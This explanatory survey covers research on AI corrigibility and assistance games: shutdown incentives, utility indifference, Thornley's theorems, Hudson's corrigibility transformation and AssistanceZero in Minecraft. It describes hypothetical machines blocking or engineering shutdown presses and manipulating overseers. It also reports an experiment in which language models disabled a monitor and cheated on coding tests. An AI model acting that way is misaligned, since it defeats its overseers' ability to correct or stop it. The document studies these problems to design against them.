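Limits on communication can also reduce deference. In the following game, adapted from one of theirs, the person sees the row, the assistant sees the column, and all twelve cells are equally likely. Each number is the value of acting, and not acting is worth 0.

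| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Row 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Row 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With no messages, the assistant does best by always asking. She agrees only in row 4, and the average payoff is 2.5. With two possible messages, it does best by asking in columns 1 and 2, telling her which of them it sees, and acting at once in column 3. This averages 3.29, compared with 3.25 for the best policy that always asks. With three messages it can report every column, and always asking is optimal again, at 3.46. (The original example has the equivalent of 1 in place of 1.5, which makes the two policies tie when there are two messages.)

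The assistant avoids oversight only when doing so raises her payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that there may still be reason to object, because the payoff in a model may not capture everything she cares about. In the file example, she might prefer the final say to an extra 0.75. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such games arise in practice. Full communication would solve the problem, but it becomes less realistic as assistants come to know more than a person has time to read.

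### An assistant that doesn't value learning

The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) doubts that AI agents will defer, partly because they might not value learning.

If the person never errs, waiting never turns out worse than acting or switching itself off, so almost any sensible assistant should be willing to wait. The assistant's attitude to risk matters once the person might be wrong.

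Suppose the assistant judges each option by its worst possible outcome. If the folder's owner might approve a harmful deletion, waiting could lead to −10, while switching off always yields 0. The assistant therefore switches itself off, even though waiting for an owner who errs one time in ten is worth 5 on average. This does little harm with the folder. But if stopping could have the worst result, as with a machine that pumps water out of a mine, the same rule could make the assistant bypass the human.

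Designers could respond by specifying an assistant that maximises expected utility. They can do this in a theoretical model, but training a neural network doesn't guarantee that it will follow any particular decision rule.

Neth's other reason is that the person's behaviour may not reveal her preferences, even to an ideal reasoner. This can happen even if she acts perfectly, as in the inference ceiling that Lazarski and Fisac describe.

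The folder owner's decisions may also reflect something other than her preferences. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that she is following bad advice, which always recommends the opposite of what would suit her. The assistant then deletes the folder without asking, just as it would if she made careless slips 45 per cent of the time. Asking repeatedly would help with slips. If asking took no time or effort, the majority of seven independent answers would be wrong only 39 per cent of the time, which is just low enough for the assistant to defer. It would not help with bad advice, because she would give the same wrong answer all seven times.

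## Deference without uncertainty about preferences

When the assistants in the last two sections deferred, they did so because a person's decision was evidence of what she wanted. Researchers have also tried to write deference into a machine's objective, so that the machine would still defer if it had a bad prior or nothing left to learn. A simple way is to reward the machine for shutting down.

### Rewarding shutdown

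Suppose a machine's task is worth 10 to it, and there is an even chance that somebody will press its shutdown button before it starts. If the button is pressed, the machine shuts down and gets a bonus b instead. By giving up 1 unit, it can either block the button or make sure that somebody presses it. Leaving the button alone is worth 5 + b/2 on average, blocking it is worth 9, and getting somebody to press it is worth b − 1. The machine therefore blocks the button if b is below 8, gets somebody to press it if b is above 12, and leaves it alone if b is in between. If interfering took only 0.1 units, the machine would leave the button alone only if b were between 9.8 and 10.2.

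*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves that a bonus can be too low or too high in this way. The paper calls a machine corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. If the bonus is too high and the machine cannot press its own button, it might do harm on purpose so that people would press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) nevertheless defends giving a machine the goal of being shut down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that such a machine would switch itself off instead of harming anyone if it escaped human control, and they consider the danger of manipulation less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

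A bonus that is right at first may not stay right. If the machine finds that its task is worth 20, a bonus of 10 is too small. Soares and colleagues therefore examine *utility indifference*, a technique from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that adjusts the bonus to match what the machine would otherwise have earned. Let U_N be the utility of the task, U_S a utility that rewards shutting down safely, and a the machine's action before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The machine gets U_N if nobody presses it and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

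f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The two cases are then worth the same on average, whatever a is, so the machine won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. After a press, it maximises U_S, because f(a) no longer depends on what it does.

But this machine won't give up anything to keep its switch working either. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software for heavy building machinery. Suppose the project is worth 10, making the machinery stop on command would take up 0.01 of that, and machinery that kept running after a shutdown would score −1,000 under U_S.

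| Software | Value if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | Compensation f | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops on command | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| keeps running | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The machine writes the dangerous software because the compensation cancels any penalty, however large. In the earlier folder example, by contrast, waiting for an owner who errs one time in ten raises an uncertain assistant's payoff from 2 to 5, so the assistant would give up almost 3 units to keep the switch working.

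Indifference can also give a machine a reason to arrange its own shutdown. In another example from Soares and colleagues, a machine gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the machine first builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the formula values this plan at 10. The researchers suggest that a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this, but consider the neglected switch harder to repair. Designers would also have to define U_S, which is difficult for a machine that is putting up a building. Stopping at once could endanger people nearby, while taking everything down safely could keep parts of the machine running for days.

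### Caring about the button

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) shows that the difficulty extends beyond machines that maximise expected utility. Its First Theorem holds that, under certain conditions, a machine that prefers what happens if its shutdown button is pressed to what happens if it isn't, or vice versa, will try to cause or prevent a press accordingly rather than leave the button alone. The conditions include that the machine has transitive preferences, plans ahead, and does not object to tampering with the button in itself.

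A machine could avoid both if it had no preference between the two outcomes. The Second Theorem suggests that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference. Suppose a machine ranks all outcomes and is indifferent between shutting down now and staying on to make 10 paperclips. If it is useful for making paperclips, it prefers 11 to 10, so it must also prefer staying on to make 11 over shutting down, and it can be indifferent at only one level of success. According to the Third Theorem, a machine patient enough to be useful will also accept losses now to influence a later press, and a more patient machine will accept larger losses.

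This seems to contradict the off-switch theorem, but the First Theorem assumes that the machine's choice affects only the probability of a press, not what it expects to follow. In the folder example, if the assistant leaves the switch alone and the owner doesn't press it, her approval makes the deletion worth 8.6 on average. If the assistant blocks the switch, the deletion is worth only 2. The assistant would rather she didn't press the switch, but only if not pressing it is her own decision. (Thornley relaxes this assumption for the Third Theorem.)

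In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes a related objection. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A machine might likewise prefer to stay on until somebody asks it to stop, then prefer to shut down, because the request is evidence of danger or because it cares about respecting people's wishes. Thorstad concludes that Thornley needs a further argument that machines would ignore such requests even when a catastrophe was possible. The objection fairly limits what the theorems establish about future AI, but it gives designers no method for building a machine that cares about requests.

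### Leaving some outcomes unranked

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training machines to have incomplete preferences. Someone who can't decide between two careers may still be undecided after one of them offers slightly better pay. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because the extra pay would settle the matter for someone who was indifferent. Thornley wants machines to have a gap between any two courses of events that differ in length, and preferences only between those of the same length. Such a machine prefers 11 paperclips to 10 if both take an hour, but has no preference between 10 in one hour and 1,000 in two, so it should have no reason to give up paperclips to delay its shutdown.

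In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train machines towards this with a reward that penalises repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. In simple grid worlds, the trained machines collected nearly as many coins as each run's length allowed, and varied the length almost at random. A forum post about the work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, adds that in unfamiliar environments the machines were significantly less likely to accept losses in order to influence when they shut down.

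Thorstad objects that people often benefit when a machine works for longer. Suppose a machine can choose between a short run, in which it can collect one coin, and a longer run, in which it can collect 100. A machine that picks the length at random averages 50.5 coins, while one that maximises coins gets 100. Both machines get the maximum score on the measure of usefulness that Cullen and colleagues adopt, because each collects all the coins it can in the time it has. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

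If people fix the length of the run and the machine knows it, there is no such loss. But designers would have to make sure that "length" ends at the event they mean by shutdown, and that the trained pattern holds outside the training environments. Another problem, which Hudson (2026) raises in *Corrigibility Transformation*, is that such a machine would treat even a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain.

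### Putting obedience first

Giving a machine a large bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction, instead of balancing shutdown against the task, doesn't guarantee obedience, because a large enough task reward can outweigh any finite bonus. If the bonus is 1,000, the machine will obey when ignoring the instruction would let it finish a task worth 900, but not when the task is worth 1,001. Even a bonus of a million can be too small, because a 1 per cent chance of a reward of 200 million is worth two million on average.

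A *lexicographic* utility avoids this by comparing outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Each outcome is a pair of numbers, with 1 or 0 for obedience followed by the task reward. The pair (1, 0) then beats both (0, 1,001) and (0, 200 million). No weighted sum of the two numbers can reproduce this ordering when task rewards have no upper limit. Benavoli and colleagues call such preferences non-Archimedean, because no amount of task reward can add up to the value of obedience. They also prove that the value of shutting down must depend on the instruction. If shutting down always scored 1, the machine would switch itself off without being asked.

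Lexical priority has its own drawbacks. The machine would prefer a plan with a 99.91 per cent chance of obeying that earns nothing to one with a 99.9 per cent chance that earns 1,000. Soares and colleagues warn that a machine told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might waste resources checking it repeatedly. A machine that gives obedience lexical priority would also obey a mistaken order, whatever the consequences for the task. And requiring it to obey the instructions it receives isn't enough, because it can fully satisfy that rule by preventing anyone from sending one, and carry on with its task.

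*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses five separate utilities. In order of priority, they reward waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The utilities are combined in a weighted sum, although Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic. The sum keeps this order of priority only because task utility stays between −B and B.

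Suppose B is 10 and the task has a weight of 1, avoiding irreversible effects 21, truth 22 and waiting 43. Waiting scores 1 and acting without approval scores −1, so failing to wait loses 2 × 43 = 86 points. In return, the machine could gain at most 44 for truth, 21 for avoiding irreversible effects and 20 for the task, a total of 85, so it waits. If B were 11, the possible gain would be 87, and waiting would no longer be guaranteed. A designer can cap task utility to keep it within the limit, but the machine then can't distinguish between outcomes above the cap, even if one is far better for the person.

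Nayebi's proof doesn't require the person to be rational. This protects her from a machine that wrongly dismisses her judgement, but it also means the self-driving car from the off-switch paper would defer to the toddler. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible machine can do harm on average. Nayebi shows that the person benefits if shutting down is harmless on average and she always stops actions she should expect to be worse than shutting down. Designers would also have to measure truth and irreversible effects accurately. If the machine learns these measures with small errors, the proven limit on its chance of misbehaving rises in proportion to the errors.

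### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson converts almost any goal into one that makes an AI accept updates, including shutdown. The original goal can't include its own preservation as an end in itself, but it needn't have anything to do with what a person wants.

The designer first gives the machine a free way to refuse updates, so that it has no reason to spend effort on blocking them. The machine then predicts how well each action would serve its original goal if it refused all updates. Its new reward for an action a is

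Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if it accepts updates,

where Q is that prediction in situation s and δ is a small bonus. The machine gets this reward as soon as it chooses, and gives no weight to later rewards, so a change of goal takes nothing away from it. Its foresight is all in the prediction.

In Hudson's example, a machine has to cross a tile to reach a target, and the tile may trigger a shutdown request. The machine can also detour to press a button that disables such requests. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour loses 2, the tile triggers a request half the time, and δ is 0.1.

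| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| go straight there, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| go straight there, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| disable requests first, then refuse | 8 | 8 |
| disable requests first, then accept | 8 | 8.1 |

With the original goal, the machine would disable shutdown requests if it were banned from refusing them. Under the transformed goal, it does best to go straight to the target and accept a shutdown if one comes. The transformation also removes the reason to build the arm in the coin example, because the coin would still land tails half the time if the machine refused to shut down.

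Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the machine performs as well as it would have with the original goal until somebody requests an update. But it has no more reason than the indifferent machine to put effort into keeping the switch working. It would still save 0.01 by leaving the stop command out of the building machinery. Hudson's extension penalises the machine for creating new AI agents that don't accept updates, but it assumes a known list of the actions that would create such agents. Designers must also specify which channels may carry an update and who may use them.

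The original goal can still harm a person before she intervenes. Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they meant to cheat. When Hudson instructed them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4 per cent of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time but still cheated in 92.2 per cent of cases. Hudson changed only the prompt, so the experiment shows that models can follow a description of the transformed goal, but it doesn't show that training would instil it.

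Training can also teach a machine when to defer without modelling anyone's preferences, and the Oversight Game, a model from 2025, takes this approach. Designers then have to attach consequences to acting and deferring that reflect what matters to the person, and she has to put up with the machine's mistakes and unnecessary questions while it learns.

### What an ordinary task objective lacks

These designs refute the claim that a machine with a fixed, known objective can't defer. Each gives the machine a fixed rule for scoring what it does, except for Thornley's incomplete preferences, which no single utility function represents, and the Oversight Game, where deference comes from learning. But the designers wrote each rule to include something about buttons, instructions or updates, which an objective like "fetch the coffee" does not include.

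*The Veto Variable* argues that even a benevolent objective may not be enough to make a machine defer to people. Suppose a machine maximises the total welfare of a million people, counting 1 for each, and ten of them control its off switch. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they will stop it and all that welfare will be lost, the expected loss is 10,000. Manipulating the ten so that they never use the switch would reduce the total by at most 10, even if it ruined their lives. This calculation assumes that the machine assigns no probability to their being right to stop it. An assistant that is uncertain about what people want can allow for that possibility. A machine with deference written into its objective can also leave the switch alone, without considering whether they are right.

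## How person and assistant settle on a joint strategy

An assistant whose objective includes no rule about deference has to act on its interpretation of the person's actions. What those actions mean depends on her policy, and her best policy depends on how the assistant will respond. Although they share an objective, they need policies that work well together, and they may have to find them without talking.

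### Two mugs

Suppose she wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability. The right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. She can't tell the assistant which she wants, but she can put out a red mug or a blue one, and she likes the two mugs equally. The table gives the average payoff for three of her policies (rows) and three of the assistant's (columns).

| | Tea in red, coffee in blue | Coffee in red, tea in blue | Always tea |
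|---|---|---|---|
| Red for tea, blue for coffee | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Blue for tea, red for coffee | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Always red | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The two pairs that earn 10 are optimal, and both are equilibria. The pair in the bottom right corner is also an equilibrium, but it earns only half as much. It resembles the equilibrium in the kitchen example where the person never fetches the jug and the assistant always pours black.

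In the pairs that earn 0, the two players follow different conventions, either of which would be optimal if both followed it, so the person gets the wrong drink every time. They would do better if the assistant ignored the mugs. If each player chooses between the two conventions by tossing a coin, half of all pairs earn 0 and the average payoff is 5. Whether using red to mean tea is a good policy therefore depends on what the assistant does with a red mug.

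In the milk jug example, one convention scored 9.7 and its reverse 9.3, so two careful players could each work out which to use. With the mugs, the players have no such reason to prefer one convention. The one-round reasoning of Lazarski and Fisac doesn't help either, because it starts from what the person would do alone, and she might pick up either mug. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted in 2016 that this problem can arise when several pairs of strategies are optimal, and left it for later work.

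Playing repeatedly lets the person and the assistant settle on a shared convention, but not if both react to each mistake. Suppose they start with opposite conventions. If both switch after the first wrong drink, the second drink is wrong too, and this can continue indefinitely. If only one switches, every drink after the first is right. In the original form of the game, the person is better placed to adjust because she knows what she wanted and sees what she got, while the assistant never sees the reward.

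### The coordinator's problem

Finding an optimal pair of strategies is a separate problem from agreeing on one, and it can be hard even for a computer that controls both players. When team members see different things, a planner has to consider everything each of them might have seen so far, and the number of possibilities multiplies with every round. The time general methods need grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

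An assistance game is easier because both players observe the state of the world and each other's actions, and the only private information is θ, which the person learns once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to prove that any assistance game can be rewritten as a POMDP. The imagined coordinator in their proof, who sees only what both players see, comes from a technique in control theory.

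The hidden state of the new problem is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S|·|Θ| of them. A game with 1,000 world states and 10 possible preferences has 10,000 hidden states. In each round the coordinator chooses a pair (δ, a_A), where a_A is the assistant's action and δ is a rule that assigns the person an action for every θ she might have. Her action is δ(θ), where θ is her actual preference. The reward is R(s, δ(θ), a_A; θ), the world moves to its next state by the usual transition rule, and θ stays the same. The coordinator then sees the new world state and the person's action.

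We still need to show that this coordinator can get exactly the same reward as the two players can. Let h be everything both players have seen so far.

For any pair of policies, the coordinator can issue the rule δ(θ) = π_H(h, θ) and the action a_A = π_A(h) after each h. For every θ, the first actions are then the same as in the original game, so the next states have the same probabilities. The same holds at every later step, so the expected reward is equal.

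Any coordinator policy gives instructions after h that depend only on h, which both players know. Each player can work out the instructions alone and follow them, so nobody has to issue them during play. The coordinator's best policy, divided between the two players, is therefore an optimal policy pair.

An agent in a POMDP can act optimally without remembering its whole history, as long as it tracks the probability of each hidden state. Here s is visible, so the assistant only has to track the probability of each θ, which is its belief. Every assistance game therefore has an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant's action depends only on s and its belief, and the person's action depends on s, the assistant's belief and θ.

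The proof doesn't solve the mug problem, because the players can work out their instructions separately only if both have the same coordinator in mind. In the mug game, two coordinators tie for best, and if the person follows one while the assistant follows the other, they earn 0.

### A faster calculation

The coordinator also has many instructions to choose from. There are |A_H|^|Θ| possible rules for the person, and each can be paired with any of the assistant's actions. For example, if the person might want any of five recipes, and each player can add one of three ingredients or wait, the coordinator has 4^5 × 4 = 4,096 options in every round.

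In 2018, Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through the rules. The standard method, value iteration, works backwards from the last round and compares plans. Let σ be a plan for the assistant, which consists of its next action a_A and a further plan v(a_H) for each action a_H that she might take. Since she knows θ and the plan says how the assistant will respond, she can calculate what each of her actions will lead to. The plan's value to a person with preference θ is then

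V_σ(s, θ) = max over a_H of [R(s, a_H, a_A; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A) · V_v(a_H)(s′, θ)].

The assistant's expected payoff from σ is the average of V_σ(s, θ) over its belief. A rule may assign a different action to each θ, so the best rule can be found by choosing the best action for each θ separately. With five recipes and four actions, this takes 20 comparisons instead of 1,024, and the planner searches only over the assistant's four actions. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal.

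In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in about 0.3 seconds. The new method also works for a person who makes mistakes, as long as her probability of taking each action depends on how good the actions are for her. It then replaces the maximum with an average weighted by those probabilities.

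The solutions contain conventions that nobody programmed. In one game the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot starts by preparing meat, which both recipes need. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she waits, because preparing an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. In the simulated kitchen of Fisac and colleagues, described earlier, the person also waited, but there the robot correctly concluded that she wanted soup. Waiting means different things in the two games because they differ in their recipes and in what the robot believes at the start. A person who moved from one kitchen to the other would have to learn the new meaning.

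Malik and colleagues also tested what happens when the person's strategy and the assistant's strategy don't match. This table shows how often the pair made the right recipe, out of four possible ones, when the person made no mistakes.

| | Robot expects her to teach | Robot expects her to act as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| She teaches | 100% | 100% |
| She acts as if alone | 74% | 70% |

Mismatched pairs do far better here than with the mugs, because adding tomatoes suggests soup under almost any convention. The 74 per cent is presumably due to chance, since a robot that expects her to act as if alone is the best response when she does. The result depends on her accuracy. When she acted as if alone and also made mistakes, success fell to between 36 and 48 per cent, depending on what the robot expected.

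Their pilot study with 12 people coordinated strategies simply by telling each person what the robot expected. Participants worked with a "student" robot that expected them to teach and an "observer" robot that expected them just to do the task. The student's advantage was not statistically significant when averaged over all the games, but it was significant with five recipes, the hardest version. Ten of the 12 preferred the student, though many participants said they had behaved the same way with both robots. The experimenters call the study very preliminary, and ten of the participants had a technical background.

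### Building houses in Minecraft

These kitchens have at most a handful of recipes. The Minecraft assistant built by Laidlaw and colleagues must handle more than 10^400 possible goals, too many to assign a probability to each. Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the person first, as described earlier, so they didn't need to search for a joint convention.

In the task, a person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. The space has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding either air or one of nine kinds of block. The person sees a blueprint of the house and the assistant doesn't. At each step, both can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives each of them over 20,000 actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. Each correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. People had built the houses in an earlier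 study, and the researchers set some aside for testing.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. The resulting assistant built nothing useful. Early in training, almost every block it places is wrong, so it mainly learns to leave blocks alone. The shared reward also depends on what the person does, which makes the effect of the assistant's own actions hard to detect. The best of many variants built 7 per cent of the house. That variant rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

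Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. The assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks are correct, so its network predicts both. From the history of the game so far, it produces four outputs:

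- a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- for every position, a probability for each kind of block that might belong there;
- a probability for each action the person might take next.

The program chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations. In each one, it picks a promising action for the assistant, draws the person's action from the network's prediction, and estimates the reward by averaging over the blocks that might belong at the affected location. It favours the actions that led to the best results. Training repeats this over many games and adjusts the network so that its outputs come closer to the actions the search favoured, the rewards that followed, the house the person wanted and the actions the person took.

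The third output makes the number of goals manageable by assigning probabilities to the contents of each of 1,100 positions rather than to whole houses. These probabilities are enough to judge a single block, because its score depends only on what belongs in that position. If the assistant is 70 per cent sure that a block is right, placing it earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If it is less than 50 per cent sure, it should expect to lose points.

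A simulated person working alone built 71 per cent of the house. With AssistanceZero's help, the total rose to 80 per cent; the assistant built 27 per cent itself, and the person's block actions fell from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers turned off the search after training and used only the first output. A version without memory did not help, which makes sense because the assistant can infer the goal only from what it has already seen.

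### Choosing a model of the person

An assistant trained with one simulated person may be useless with a different one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, and in half of the sessions an experienced player acted as the assistant. Some models maximised reward, some imitated the recordings, and some used piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but stays close to what the imitation model would do. The table shows one model of each kind. Prediction error measures how poorly the model predicted people's actions when they built alone, so lower is better.

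| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| maximises reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| real people | – | 80% |

The reward maximiser builds much faster than people do. The imitator predicts each action best but builds too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulate. The piKL model predicts nearly as well and builds at about the human pace. When the researchers paired each assistant with every model, the assistants trained with reward maximisers did worst overall and those trained with piKL did best. This is evidence against training an assistant with an ideally rational partner and expecting it to work well with everyone else.

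In their theory, Laidlaw and colleagues assume for simplicity that the person's action depends only on the state and θ, and cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal policy has this form. But the policy in the 2016 result also depends on the assistant's belief. If the person's action doesn't depend on that belief, she can't stop teaching once the assistant has understood. In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues' best models did use the history of the game, because that improved prediction.

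### Comparison with other training methods

The researchers then built two assistants using methods similar to those behind commercial products. The first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions with the blueprint removed. It acted only when it was confident, much as a code-completion tool does. The second was the same model, trained further to imitate the experienced human assistant. This further training is called supervised fine-tuning, and developers usually start with it when they turn a language model into an assistant. All the assistants worked with the piKL model of the person.

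| Assistant | Person's block actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| none | 245 | – |
| prediction only | 240 | 2.3% |
| prediction, then imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison does not include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so it doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF. In RLHF, which usually follows fine-tuning, people compare a model's outputs and training favours the ones they prefer. More than half of an assistant's actions here are movements, and it is unclear how people would judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. The imitator also learned how to help only from the recorded sessions with the expert, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated person for as long as its designers liked. Part of AssistanceZero's advantage may come from that practice.

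To test the assistants, 16 participants each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. For the other four, they worked alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody told them which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

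The assistant cooperated in several ways that weren't written into its reward. When a person outlined the foundation of a house, the assistant dug it out. It worked out the shape of a roof from the first few blocks and finished the roof while the person built something else. In one case it made the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Participants were especially impressed by how it learned from corrections.

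The correction works without prior agreement because people already break blocks to get rid of them. The assistant only has to generalise from one block to its neighbours. We can't tell from the study whether people and the assistant would develop their own conventions, because each participant built only one house with it.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. The actions would be the two players' messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the person, and another, which could read the description, would judge the result. An assistant that failed at the task would gain nothing by convincing the simulated person that it had succeeded, unless it also convinced the judge.

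### Learning a convention during play

AssistanceZero fits the assistant to a person whose way of acting is fixed in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead let both players learn while they play a game of T rounds. The person's preferences, θ, can change every round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the game starts. The assistant sees the reward it has just earned, but not what its other options would have earned. Each reward is between 0 and 1.

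If there are N preferences, and the person has M_H actions and the assistant has M_A, there are M_H^N · M_A^(M_H) pairs of policies. With 10 preferences and 5 actions for each player, that is 5^15, or about 30 billion. A computer checking a million pairs per second would take eight and a half hours to check them all, and with 20 preferences it would take more than 9,000 years.

Much of this work is unnecessary, because once we fix the assistant's policy, the person's best action for each preference is easy to find, as in the calculation by Malik and colleagues. We then need to search only the assistant's policies. With five actions each, there are 5^5 = 3,125 of them, but their number still grows exponentially, and with 20 actions each there are about 10^26.

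The researchers measure success by *assistance regret*, which compares what the two earned with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same preferences:

α · (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward they actually earned).

With α = 1, this is the full shortfall from the best pair's score. The algorithms achieve α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, in time polynomial in the size of the game. If the best pair would have earned 800 points over 1,000 rounds, the target is about 506, and the players' average shortfall from that target shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

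### Why 0.63

The factor is easiest to understand when her actions serve only as signals. Suppose she has one of six possible tastes, and the assistant can make three breakfasts. Breakfast A suits tastes 1, 2 and 3, breakfast B suits 4, 5 and 6, and breakfast C suits 1, 2, 4 and 5. She has only two signals, so the assistant can respond with at most two different breakfasts. A planner that starts with the breakfast that suits the most tastes picks C, and adding A or B then brings the total to only five. The best choice is A and B, which together suit all six.

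This greedy method can't do much worse. With k signals, adding the best k breakfasts to those already chosen would close the gap between the planner's coverage and the optimum, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well, so each choice leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k choices, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the optimum. This bound is a quarter for two signals and approaches 1/e, about 0.37, as k grows, so the method always achieves at least 63% of the optimum.

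In most assistance games the person's actions also affect the reward directly, so the greedy argument isn't enough. But each new option for her still adds less the more options she already has, which is the property the greedy argument relies on. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use an algorithm that gradually improves a mixture of possible responses and then rounds it to an actual policy, keeping at least 0.63 of the mixture's value on average.

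They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more. Choosing k breakfasts to suit as many tastes as possible is the *maximum coverage* problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that beating 1 − 1/e on it is NP-hard. If two players could efficiently learn to do better in every assistance game, their method could be used to solve such problems, and every problem in the class NP would have a fast randomised algorithm, which few computer scientists believe. The result concerns the hardest games, and many others, such as the one with the mugs, are easy.

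### One player steady, one adapting

The players also have to coordinate while they learn. The researchers' solution is to keep one player's plan mostly fixed while the other adjusts. The person calculates a policy for both players and follows her own half. Her algorithm changes its plan only about √T times in T rounds. For each of her actions, the assistant learns which response has been earning the most, and it changes its response when the old one stops working.

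The total regret is at most the regret of her calculation plus what the assistant loses while adapting to her changes of plan. If she changes plan p times over T rounds, standard methods keep the assistant's loss to about √(Tp). With p = √T, this is T^(3/4), the rate the paper proves, leaving out constants and logarithms. For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000.

The players can reduce the rate to √T if they share some information beforehand. Both receive the same random string of the person's actions and a code that translates sequences of her actions into policies for the assistant. When she changes plan, she plays the string to alert the assistant and then uses the code to tell it its new policy, so it doesn't have to learn the policy by trial and error. With five actions each and a million rounds, the string takes 18 actions and the policy another 5. A thousand changes of plan would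 then use 23,000 rounds, and the probability that she ever plays the string by accident is below one in a million. The saving is small over a million rounds, which would take 27 years at a hundred rounds a day, and becomes large only in much longer games.

No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, but no one yet knows whether players can reach √T without first sharing a string.

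Her half of this arrangement is implausible as a description of people, since nobody runs an optimisation algorithm to decide which mug to put out. The assistant's half is more practical. It needs to know only its own actions and the reward it receives. It needs no model of her, so it can't go wrong by misjudging how she thinks. But it does need an accurate reward after every round. If that reward is a rating she gives, her careless or mistaken ratings introduce errors that the theorem doesn't cover.

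The guarantee also requires that her preferences don't depend on what the players have done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show why with a game where she has three possible preferences and two signals, and the assistant earns 1 by guessing her preference. A fixed pair of policies can get any two of the three right, so in hindsight the best pair succeeds in at least two thirds of the rounds. Suppose an opponent chooses her preference each round, knowing how the players have behaved so far but not what they are about to do. For each signal, the assistant can guess at most one preference with probability above one half. There are only two signals, so the assistant guesses at least one of the three preferences correctly at most half the time, and the opponent picks that one. The players then fall short of the best pair by at least one round in six, however long they play.

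The person and the assistant can't avoid this problem by randomising, because they would have to randomise separately and would sometimes select policies that don't match. A real person's tastes may well change in response to what her assistant has been serving her, even though they aren't chosen to defeat it, and the theorem then no longer guarantees that the two will learn to work together.

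## What changes when the assistant serves several people

A person who has an assistant to herself has no reason to mislead it about her interests, but household robots, recommendation systems and self-driving cars often affect several people who want different things. The assistant then has to weigh their wishes against each other, and each person may gain by misleading it.

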